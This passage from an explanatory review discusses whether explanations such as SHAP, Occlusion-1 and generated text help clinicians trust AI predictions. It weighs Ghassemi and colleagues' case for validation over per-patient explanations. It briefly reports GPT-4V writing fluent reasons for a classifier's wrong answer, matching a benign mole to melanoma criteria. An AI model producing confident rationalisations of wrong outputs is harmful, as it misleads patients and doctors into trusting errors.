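The results for lay people in dermatology are a further warning, since fluent text was the most persuasive explanation when the model was wrong. However, GPT-4V wrote that text by taking the classifier's answer and giving reasons for it, rather than translating SHAP values into words. In one case, the answer was wrong and GPT-4V matched the features of an atypical but benign mole to the criteria for melanoma. When text is generated from SHAP values, a developer can at least check every statement against a fixed set of numbers.

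Developers could limit the risk by using fixed sentence templates instead of free text. The cancer experiment did this with its Occlusion-1 sentences, which were exact because Occlusion-1 measures only how much the prediction changes if one entry changes. Rago and colleagues found SHAP harder to put into words. A developer who wants readable sentences may do better to choose a simpler quantity than to paraphrase a complicated one. The bars would then no longer add up as they do in SHAP, but doctors may not need that to decide whether to believe a prediction.

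It is still unknown whether translation improves decisions. The blood experiment measured how far clinicians moved towards the advice. In the dermatology study, the written explanation was the addition that helped doctors least, though it improved their sense of when they were likely to be right.

### Should explanations guide individual decisions at all?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam rejected both remedies in a 2021 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They argued that current methods only approximate what a model does and can't guarantee an accurate explanation for a particular patient. Even a faithful explanation shows what the model used without showing whether the model used it sensibly, and people tend to judge that by what they already believe. In their view, doctors want to know whether they can rely on the system, and careful testing on the hospital's own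 patients and on outside ones answers that more directly. They would keep explanations for developers and auditors, who can look for patterns across many cases.

Much of the later evidence fits this view. The heat maps in Jabbour's experiment did not help clinicians recover from biased advice. The neurosurgeons benefited from the prediction, but its explanation added no measurable benefit. One of the sonographers, whose estimates got slightly worse with explanations, said that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation they needed. Ghassemi, who also co-wrote the dermatology study, said in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) that "both AI and explainability methods can engage automation bias in humans".

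The premise about fidelity is weaker for some models than for others. Tree SHAP computes its values exactly, and anyone can check an Occlusion-1 figure by changing one entry and rerunning the model. For these methods, the objection has to rest on how readers use a correct explanation.

A defender of explanations can also point out that validation measures average performance. If a model is right for 90% of patients, the doctor still doesn't know which patients it is wrong about. The doctor has to decide about one person, who may have had a transplant or an unusual treatment that the model doesn't account for. An explanation chart might also have exposed the flaw in the asthma model described earlier. Validation would not have, because the model's predictions were accurate for patients who received the usual aggressive care.

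Ghassemi and colleagues could accept the asthma example but argue that an auditor could find the error once, before anyone used the model, whereas busy doctors would each have to notice it themselves. For the unusual patient, what matters is the doctor's own knowledge of the transplant, which the doctor has with or without a chart. Experiments with wrong advice have so far given little support to the claim that a chart helps doctors recognize such cases.

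However, telling clinicians that a model has been validated does not by itself change their decisions. Kostopoulou and colleagues told half of their GPs that the algorithm came from a study of 2.5 million patients and distinguished correctly between patients with and without cancer about 90% of the time. These GPs liked the algorithm more than the others did, but the information had no discernible effect on their referrals. A hospital that replaces the charts with accuracy figures would still need to check whether its doctors follow the model when they should.
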